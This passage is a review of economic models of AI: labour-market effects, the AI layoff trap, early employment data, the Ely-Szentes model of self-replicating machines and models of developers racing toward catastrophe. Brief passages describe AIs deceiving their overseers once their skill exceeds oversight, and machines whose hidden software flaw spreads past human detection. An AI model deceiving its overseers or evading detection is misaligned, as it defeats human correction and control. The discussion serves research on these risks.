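Erdil accepts much of this. He expects wages to rise at first but eventually fall, and thinks people can make up the difference by owning capital. Mowshowitz doubts they would keep the capital for long, since property rights have never been secure over long periods.

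### Forty percent unemployment or a three-day week

Tabarrok is much more relaxed about a fall in the demand for work. In Marginal Revolution's *AI, Unemployment and Work* (2026), he compares the prediction that AI will cause 40 percent unemployment with the prediction that it will bring a three-day week. Both describe roughly the same fall in work, although the first sounds catastrophic and the second wonderful.

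If 100 people each work 40 hours a week, they work 4,000 hours in total. If 40 of them are unemployed, the other 60 work 2,400 hours, the same total as if all 100 worked three eight-hour days a week.

America has already had a reduction of this size. Annual working hours fell 40 percent, from nearly 3,000 in 1870 to about 1,800 today, without a matching rise in unemployment. Tabarrok estimates that work's share of a person's life fell even more, from about 30 percent in 1870 to about 10 percent now, because childhood and retirement also became longer.

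Total hours worked are the same in his two futures, but incomes differ. At $30 an hour, the 60 people who keep their jobs each earn $1,200 a week and the other 40 earn nothing. Under the three-day week, everyone earns $720. For the shorter week to feel like a holiday rather than a pay cut, the hourly wage has to rise to $50. Wages rose enormously after 1870, but employers had no substitute for most workers then. If AI caps the wage, the extra income has to come from a source other than wages.

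People also can't always share the remaining work by each working fewer hours. If AI takes all of a translator's work and none of a plumber's, a shorter week for plumbers doesn't help a translator who can't do plumbing. Employers will often prefer 60 full-time workers to 100 part-time ones, because each extra employee needs training and management. Lichtenberg found executives using the time that AI saves to produce more, with no sign of shorter hours.

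Tabarrok knows that the result depends on distribution. He argues that governments have more control over how people share work than over how AI changes the total amount of work, and he suggests an "AI dividend" and more public holidays. These are sensible proposals, but governments would have to adopt them. He has not shown that competition among employers would lead to the three-day week by itself.

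### The layoff trap

Employers also have a stake in who gets the income, because workers are customers. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) presents a model in which firms automate so much that they reduce their own profits, even though every firm can foresee this.

The model has *N* identical firms in one industry, and each decides what share of its jobs to automate. A worker costs *w* and an AI doing the same job costs *c*, so automating a job saves *s* = *w* − *c*. Each further job is harder to automate than the last. Workers spend a fraction λ of their income on the industry's products. Those who lose their jobs recover a fraction η of their old pay, from a new job or from benefits. Every automated job therefore reduces the industry's sales by

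ℓ = λ(1 − η)*w*.

In the basic version, firm owners spend nothing on the industry's products. All the firms sell at the same price and share the lost sales equally, so a firm that automates a job keeps the whole saving *s* but bears only ℓ/*N* of the loss. Its rivals bear the rest, which is an externality.

This simplified example uses invented numbers and leaves out the growing difficulty of automation. Ten firms can each save $20,000 by automating one job, but each automated job costs the industry $50,000 in lost profit, spread equally over all ten. A firm that automates saves $20,000 and loses $5,000, so it gains $15,000. The other nine lose $45,000 between them, leaving the group $30,000 worse off.

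| Change in one firm's profit | The other nine hold back | The other nine automate a job each |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | $0 | −$45,000 |
| It automates a job | +$15,000 | −$30,000 |

In both columns, the firm does $15,000 better by automating, so all ten firms automate and each loses $30,000. Unlike a bank run, this game has only one equilibrium, so more optimistic expectations would not help. A promise to hold back would not help either, because each firm would profit by breaking it and its rivals could not easily check what it was doing inside its offices.

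More competition makes the problem worse. A monopolist would bear the full $50,000 and would not automate the job. With two firms, each would bear $25,000, which still exceeds the saving. With three, the share drops below $17,000 and automation begins. In the full model, automation gets harder as more jobs are automated, so firms usually automate only some of them. With seven firms and the values that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas use for their charts, each firm automates 65 percent of its jobs, though all of them would earn the highest profit if each automated 35 percent.

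They propose a tax on each automated job equal to the loss that falls on rivals, ℓ(1 − 1/*N*). In the illustration, the tax is $45,000, which turns the firm's $15,000 gain into a $30,000 loss, the same as the group's. A tax on profits does not work, because a 30 percent tax would leave the firm with $10,500 of its gain and the same reason to automate. A universal basic income supports living standards but does not change the firm's calculation. Retraining helps because workers who find good new jobs keep spending. If they recover all their former pay, the externality disappears, and if they earn more than before, firms automate too little.

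The result depends heavily on what happens to the money that used to pay wages. When an $80,000 AI system replaces a $100,000 worker, the $80,000 goes to the AI's suppliers, who have employees and shareholders of their own, but the model treats it as lost to the industry. One extension lets owners spend some of their profits on the industry's products, which shrinks the problem but does not usually remove it. The model also has no central bank that could cut interest rates when spending falls.

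Firms are trapped under the model's assumptions, but lower prices give another reason to doubt that society as a whole loses. In the basic model, firms keep producing and selling the same quantity, so weaker demand only lowers the price, and anyone who still has an income gets the same goods for less. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas leave out this benefit because they add up wages and profits in dollars, and they acknowledge a similar omission when they discuss more productive AI.

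They also acknowledge that the model covers one industry in one period, and that a tax in one country could push automation abroad. They think most of their simplifications understate the danger, although they grant that displaced workers recover more income as time passes. They say falling profits together with mass layoffs would be evidence for the trap, since ordinary cost-cutting should raise profits.

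### A model with a 23 percent employment loss

*Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment* (Wang and Wong 2025), which the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond issued as a working paper in 2026, gives a more precise and more alarming estimate. It assumes that AI improves by learning from the people who use it at work. Better AI makes those workers more productive, but it also gives employers more chances to replace them. If employers replace too many, AI has fewer people to learn from and stops improving.

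The model can settle in three ways. AI may never take off, and employment stays where it was. AI may improve without limit while people keep their jobs, because their rising productivity makes them worth employing. Or AI may reach a limited level and leave many people out of work. In the last case, AI stops improving when its learning offsets its decay, so that μ*H* = δ, where *H* is the share of people employed, μ is how fast AI learns from them, and δ is how fast its capability decays.

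Wang and Wong chose the model's numbers to match outside evidence. They assumed that unemployment was 5 percent before AI and that 28 percent of job seekers found work each month, as in recent American data. They took a 14 percent productivity gain from a study of customer-support workers. They set the learning rate μ at 0.632 a year and the decay rate δ at 0.462 a year. With these numbers, productivity more than triples, but employment falls from 95 percent to 0.462/0.632, or about 73 percent, a loss of 23 percent. About half of the loss comes in the first five years.

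The size of the loss depends on how fast AI learns and how fast its abilities decay, as Wang and Wong noted in an earlier version, and their figures for both are shaky. They take the learning speed from 0.001, a common setting for how far a training program adjusts an AI model at each step, but treat it as the amount AI learns in an hour of use at work, which is a different quantity. They take the decay speed from Moore's law, a rule about progress in computer chips, which they convert into an 18-month half-life for AI's abilities. They report that the training setting ranges from 0.0001 to 0.01. Doubling it from 0.001 would cut employment to about 37 percent by the same formula, and halving it would prevent AI from taking off.

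With these numbers, the 23 percent loss is the model's only equilibrium. Other plausible numbers produce more than one. If firms have 95 percent of the bargaining power over wages instead of half, the economy could settle at either the high-unemployment outcome or the one with unlimited improvement, because firms' expectations are self-fulfilling. Firms that expect workers to become much more productive keep them, and AI learns from them, while firms that expect less replace their workers. An observer could not tell from present-day data which outcome the economy was heading toward.

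Wang and Wong recommend a subsidy for jobs that AI threatens, because an employed worker improves AI for everyone and the employer ignores that benefit. Like the automation tax, the subsidy would make replacing a worker less attractive, though the argument for it is different.

### The evidence in 2026

Cowen sides with the optimists on the total number of jobs. Fortune (2026) reported in May that he had told a conference in New York, "AI will not bring mass unemployment". He still expects AI to change most jobs and thinks the adjustment will be hard. Tabarrok had gone further in April, telling Lichtenberg that AI had so far only increased the number of jobs.

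That was too strong, at least for young people in the occupations where AI can do the most. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. It found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in these occupations had fallen 16 percent relative to other occupations, after allowing for shocks to their employers, while experienced workers' employment was stable. The losses were concentrated where AI replaces workers rather than assists them.

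More recent American results differ on whether this has raised unemployment. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no spike in recent graduates' unemployment in June, July and August 2026 compared with earlier summers. Their unemployment also did not rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or of young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but were not officially unemployed raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate also showed no significant increase. In November, however, Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, found that unemployment since late 2022 had risen more in occupations more exposed to AI, especially among the young.

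Both can be right. Many graduates work in occupations that AI has barely affected, so trouble in a few fields may not show up in an overall average. A 16 percent relative decline in some occupations can also mean that young people took different jobs.

Kaymak also examined how unemployment had risen, and the findings fit Wang and Wong's model badly. In the model, employers replace workers faster, but unemployed workers also find jobs faster because firms are creating vacancies. Kaymak found that workers in exposed occupations were not leaving their jobs any faster but were taking longer to find new ones. The model's fall in employment of 11.5 percentage points within five years also looks far too fast if the five years start around 2023, when the model's job-finding data end.

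Slow hiring can do harm. If a tenth of a firm's staff leave every year and it replaces only half of them, it shrinks by 5 percent a year without dismissing anyone, which hurts people looking for their first job. But French firms do not seem to be shrinking in this way. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 article by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues for the Banque de France, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations. It also found that fewer contracts were ending, and that total employment at firms that use AI intensively did not differ significantly from employment at other firms.

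## What formal models say about competing machines and racing developers

Cowen thinks that people who predict a catastrophe from AI should be able to write down a model of it. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, had argued that natural selection probably favours AIs over humans, and he put the probability of doom above 80 percent. In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (April 2023), Cowen replied that evolutionary biology and economics are full of models, and asked why Hendrycks hadn't built one. He wanted the model to include the tendency of people to copy and recommend the AIs that please them, which he expected would make AIs evolve to please people, at least for a while. He also wanted it to include the option of giving AIs contracts that reward good work, as people do with human employees.

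Cowen then repeated the challenge on the podcast EconTalk. *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes him as saying that 20 years of serious discussion had not produced a single model, whereas anyone can inspect models of COVID or climate change and test them against data.

One commenter had built a simulation in which alignment rises at first, then falls rapidly once the AIs' skill at deception exceeds people's ability to oversee them. The commenter said Cowen agreed that it was cool but not actual evidence. Another pointed to a model by Joe Carlsmith, which multiplies the probabilities of a chain of conditions but doesn't model how actors respond to one another. A third thought any mathematics would be a "pretense of knowledge", because nobody knows what an AGI would want. That goes too far, because a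 model that forecasts nothing can still be useful for showing which assumptions a conclusion depends on.

### Asking the worriers to invest

In 2026 Cowen asked the worriers for investments that follow from their forecasts. In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), he suggested spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on out-of-the-money puts and keeping the rest of their money in the market. A put is the right to sell an asset at a fixed price. If that price is far below today's, the put is cheap and pays only in a crash. Few worriers buy such puts, and Cowen suspects that, deep down, they don't expect things to be so bad.

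The journalist Tom Chivers objected that his median expectation is an enormous boom, with some risk that AI kills everyone, so betting against the market would lose money in the boom and be pointless if everyone died. Cowen answered that most of the bad scenarios include a period of great alarm, when the owner of a put option could profit.

Suppose a put costs $5,000 and pays $100,000 in a crash, and someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance of catastrophe this year. If half of all catastrophes begin with a crash, the put has a 5 percent chance of paying out and just breaks even on average. But the buyer would receive the money shortly before dying, when it is worth much less to them than usual. Someone can therefore accept the 10 percent estimate and still reasonably decline to buy the put. Cowen's answer also fails against Mowshowitz's delegation argument, in which firms prosper while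 people lose control of them, so share prices might rise throughout.

Yglesias (2026) reports in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* that people worried about AI safety have mostly given him bullish investment advice, such as buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia. Both they and the optimists expect AI to transform the economy, and for an investor that matters more than a chance of extinction. An investor who bets against AI is betting that it is a bubble.

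Interest rates are better evidence of what investors expect. Cowen (2026), in *Wednesday assorted links*, quoted Yglesias's point that nobody would lend at 5 percent in an all-or-nothing scenario, since the lender would either never be repaid or miss a stock market boom. A lender who would accept 5 percent in a safe world, but sees a 10 percent chance that nobody will be alive to collect, would need to charge 1.05/0.9 − 1, or nearly 17 percent. Ordinary interest rates would suggest that investors as a whole don't expect such a scenario.

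Bond prices would not show that investors are right. Prices usually become accurate because people who know better make money by correcting them, but people who bet correctly on the end of the world would never collect. They could borrow now and spend the money beforehand, but banks would not lend them enough to move the bond market.

### Machines that make machines

By October 2023, Jeffrey Ely and Balazs Szentes had written a paper modeling AI in a competitive economy. Cowen welcomed it in Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), writing that "we finally have a model of some of these claims".

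In the model in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024), every firm runs one machine and buys electricity for it. The machine can make new machines or goods for people. Its software sets *h*, the number of copies it makes of itself before it makes anything for people. Machines wear out after one use, so the efficient machine has *h* = 1. It replaces itself once, and the rest of its output goes to people.

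Suppose a machine has enough electricity for three units of output. An efficient machine makes one copy of itself and two units of goods. A small error in the software produces a machine that makes 1.1 copies and 1.9 units of goods. If firms can't tell the two apart, the number of faulty machines grows by 10 percent a generation while the number of efficient ones stays the same. Starting from one machine in 1,000, the faulty machines would catch up in about 73 generations. Further errors can produce machines that copy themselves even more, and those spread faster still. The supply of electricity is fixed, so as machines multiply each gets less of it, until each can only just replace itself and people get nothing.

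Whether this happens depends on what buyers know about the machines' software. If they know every machine's software, a machine that makes too many copies can have a price of zero. Its copies are then worthless, so no firm pays for the electricity to make them, and that type of machine dies out. Here the model lets people choose the AIs that please them, as Cowen demands, and the choice protects them. If buyers know nothing about the software, all machines sell at the same price. An efficient equilibrium still exists, but a few self-promoting machines are enough to destroy it, and the only stable equilibrium is the one with no goods for people.

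Ely and Szentes are most interested in the case between these, where buyers see a reading of how many copies a machine's maker produced, with a random error of at most *a*. An efficient maker's reading never exceeds 1 + *a*. Suppose people destroy every new machine whose reading is higher than that. A line that makes *h* copies then grows each generation by a factor of

*h* × (the probability that the reading is no higher than 1 + *a*).

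If *a* is 0.1 and the probability of an error falls linearly with its size, reaching zero at the limit, a machine that makes 1.01 copies is detected only 0.5 percent of the time. The factor is 1.01 × 0.995, or about 1.005, so the line spreads. Ely and Szentes prove that some small deviation can spread this way however small *a* is, because as the deviation gets smaller, the chance of detection shrinks faster than the advantage from copying. The only stable equilibrium again leaves people with nothing.

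The proof works only if errors taper off in this way. If every error between −0.1 and 0.1 were equally likely, the same machine would be caught 5 percent of the time, the factor would be 1.01 × 0.95, or 0.96, and the line would die out. Ely and Szentes exclude this case by assuming that the error has a continuous probability density. The claim that any lack of transparency is fatal therefore depends on how the errors are distributed as well as how large they are. Buyers in the model also treat a machine with a reading of 1.09 the same as one with a reading of 1.00, because they believe that all machines on sale are efficient. Buyers who knew that faulty machines existed would pay less for the machine with the higher reading.

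The most important assumption is that machines install their own software on everything they build, and that people can cut the power but can't correct the software. Today a developer stores a model as a file and can check that a copy is identical, which leaves little room for copying errors. The story is more plausible when one AI helps train another, an example Ely and Szentes give, because a bad tendency could pass to the new model unnoticed.

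Cowen proposed dropping constant returns to scale, so that rising costs slow the machines' reproduction, and letting some machines multiply at other machines' expense instead of people's. He also asked again for contracts, because the only human strategy he found in the draft was to destroy a faulty machine after detecting it. Contracts would help with an AI that responds to rewards, but each machine in this model carries out its *h* without responding to anything.

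In this model, all the danger comes from small alignment failures that market participants cannot see. The model therefore does not formalize the delegation argument, which holds even if every AI obeys its user.

### Do AI agents reach the equilibrium?

Hadfield and Koh's survey for economists, *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), discusses Ely and Szentes alongside research on AI agents that shop for people. These agents may misjudge what their users want. Prices still reflect what people want if the mistakes are independent and average out, and no single shopper can affect prices, but this can fail if many agents favour the same marketplace. Ely and Szentes's result is an extreme version of this failure, in which AI also does the producing. The survey also covers pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high and agents that bargain for their owners. Hadfield and Koh doubt that economists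 can just relabel the people in their models as AI agents, because small differences in behaviour can have large effects when many agents interact.

*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) tested this by repeating a 1962 experiment with language models in place of people. In the original, the economist Vernon Smith showed that people trading in a simple market, each knowing only their own valuation or cost, soon arrive at the price where supply equals demand.

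Each market had 11 buyers and 11 sellers. The buyers' maximum prices and the sellers' minimum prices both ran from $0.75 to $3.25 in 25-cent steps. In equilibrium, six units change hands at $2.00. Each trader could buy or sell one unit in each of five rounds. The program picked traders at random, up to 300 times a round, and each could improve on the best offer so far or accept the best one from the other side. The instructions were to maximise profit. Struski and colleagues ran every market ten times with each of three models.

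| Traders | Trades in round 5 | Average price in round 5 | Spread of prices around $2.00, round 1 to round 5 | Share of possible gains achieved in round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Smith, 1962) | 6 | $2.03 | 11.8% to 3.5% | not given |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.2 | $2.13 | 27.6% to 11.7% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | $1.82 | 20.1% to 15.6% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | $2.24 | 24.7% to 28.1% | 72% |

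Only the smallest model, GPT-5.4 mini, moved steadily towards the equilibrium, and it still fell well short of the students in Smith's market experiments. GPT-5.4 did worst because its traders kept improving their offers one cent at a time until the round ended. They also gave in strangely early. After one side's opening offer, the first trader to reply from the other side nearly always named its own limit price, which would leave it no profit.

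These markets had not reached equilibrium in the sense the maxim requires. A buyer willing to pay $3.25 who ends a round with nothing would have gained by accepting almost any offer. The traders might have reached equilibrium with more time, since they knew that a round had a cap but not how close it was, and there were only five rounds. The models also date from early 2026, and firms will tend to keep the agents that make money. Still, the results are a reason for caution about the kind of simulation that excites Cowen, in which language models stand in for people. Collusion also becomes harder to detect, because a price above the competitive level may only mean that the agents trade badly.

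### A race between two developers

Race dynamics are the pressure on rival developers to move faster or take more risk than each would choose if the others held back. They can arise in a game with only two developers. The table gives one developer's payoffs, and the other's are symmetrical.

| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 3 | 1 |
| It races | 4 | 2 |

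This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the cash game the economist offered his children. If the developers play once, the only equilibrium is for both to race, which gets them 2 each.

Repetition can change that. Suppose each developer sees what the other did, and a single breach ends restraint for good. A developer that breaks the truce gains 1 now and loses 1 in every later round, because it gets 2 instead of 3. If each round counts *d* times as much as the one before, the later losses add up to

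*d* + *d*² + *d*³ + … = *d*/(1 − *d*).

That is at least 1, the size of the gain, when *d* is at least one half. Holding back can then last, but it isn't guaranteed to, because racing in every round is still an equilibrium.

The value of *d* includes the chance that there will be another round. A developer that cares 90 percent as much about the next round as about this one, but thinks the race has an even chance of being over by then, has a *d* of 0.45 and will break the truce. Slow detection also makes restraint harder. If a breach stays hidden for one extra round, the cheat collects 4 twice, and *d* must be at least 0.71 for the truce to hold.

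AI agents may have a way to cooperate that people lack. Hadfield and Koh describe research on agents that can read each other's source code. Each can make its cooperation depend on the other's program, so cooperation becomes an equilibrium even in a game they play only once.

### When the race itself can end in disaster

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind answered "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, start from these remarks and ask why coordination is so difficult.

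In their model, two firms advance their technology at the same speed until each decides to stop, after which it cannot restart. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm is advancing, there is some chance per unit of time, called the hazard, of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. The hazard depends only on the leader's technology and disappears when both have stopped.

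A firm compares the hazard with the rate at which further progress would raise its profit if its rival stood still. Fudenberg and Koh use τᴿ for the moment when the hazard reaches that rate. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, neither goes past τᴿ in any equilibrium. A firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and then want to stop as well.

Precise monitoring therefore puts a limit on the race, but the limit can be very dangerous. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, progress raises a firm's profit at a rate of 0.8, of which 0.3 comes from a more valuable product and 0.5 from taking the rival's share. The hazard starts at 0.2 and grows exponentially at a rate of 0.4, so it reaches the limit of 0.8 at about time 3.5. But two firms that advance together can't both take share from each other, so if they could commit to stopping at the same moment, they would stop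 when the hazard reached 0.3, at about time 1.0. The chance of disaster would then be 22 percent, compared with 78 percent if they go on to the limit. The numbers are illustrative, but in this example two rational firms with perfect information go far beyond the point that would suit them both.

When news of a stop arrives late, the firm that stops first loses ground to its rival while the hazard continues. If the news is slow enough, racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium, though there are also equilibria in which both firms stop. With faster news, every equilibrium ends in a stop, but each firm is tempted to keep advancing until it has confirmed that its rival has stopped. If both wait, the race continues past τᴿ. Under some further conditions, the expected overrun is at most roughly proportional to the delay in the news, so it approaches zero as monitoring becomes perfect.

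Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that the other is a "crazy type" that will never stop. If the firms put a low probability on their rival being rational, both race until disaster in every equilibrium. If that probability is intermediate, stopping at once and racing for ever are both equilibria. If it is high, two rational firms are unlikely to race for ever. For the values used in the paper's charts, with an average delay of two units of time, the intermediate range is roughly 9 to 17 percent. The range is this low because, in this example, a safe stop is worth more than eight times as much as racing on.

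Partial improvements in monitoring can make matters worse. Firms that give each other about an 8 percent chance of being rational can agree to stop together when the average monitoring delay is above 2.3 units. Once the delay falls below that, each prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops. Stopping becomes possible again only when the delay is below about 0.56. Clark, in *Import AI 468*, draws a parallel with nuclear arms control and concludes that a slowdown needs both transparency and verification. That is a reasonable goal, but a small improvement in monitoring between very distrustful rivals might be worse than none.

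The model also assumes that both firms know the hazard. Real developers disagree about it, and one that thinks the danger is small will keep going after its rival wants to stop. The model further assumes that stopping makes everyone safe. Fudenberg and Koh show that if the danger from existing technology persists after firms stop, a uniformly higher hazard prolongs the race, because firms that already expect to lose everything have less to protect.

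A firm in that model can only advance or stop. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let firms choose their speed. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and disaster is possible only when capabilities get ahead of safety. Depending on the risk, the profits and the speed of safety research, racing, keeping pace with safety, or both can be equilibria. Keeping pace is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until they release them.

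*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates two causes of racing. Labs compete for a prize that favours the fastest, and each of *N* labs counts only 1/*N* of the danger its research creates, much as firms in "The AI Layoff Trap" count only part of the sales they destroy. With both causes, the research rate in the calibrated model is 50 percent. Removing only the contest for the prize lowers the rate to 0.33 percent, with a 12 percent chance of catastrophe. Keeping the contest but making each lab count all the danger it adds lowers the rate to 3.1 percent, with a 33 percent chance of catastrophe. On these figures, an agreement to share the prize would reduce the risk more than a rule that made each lab pay in full for the danger it adds.
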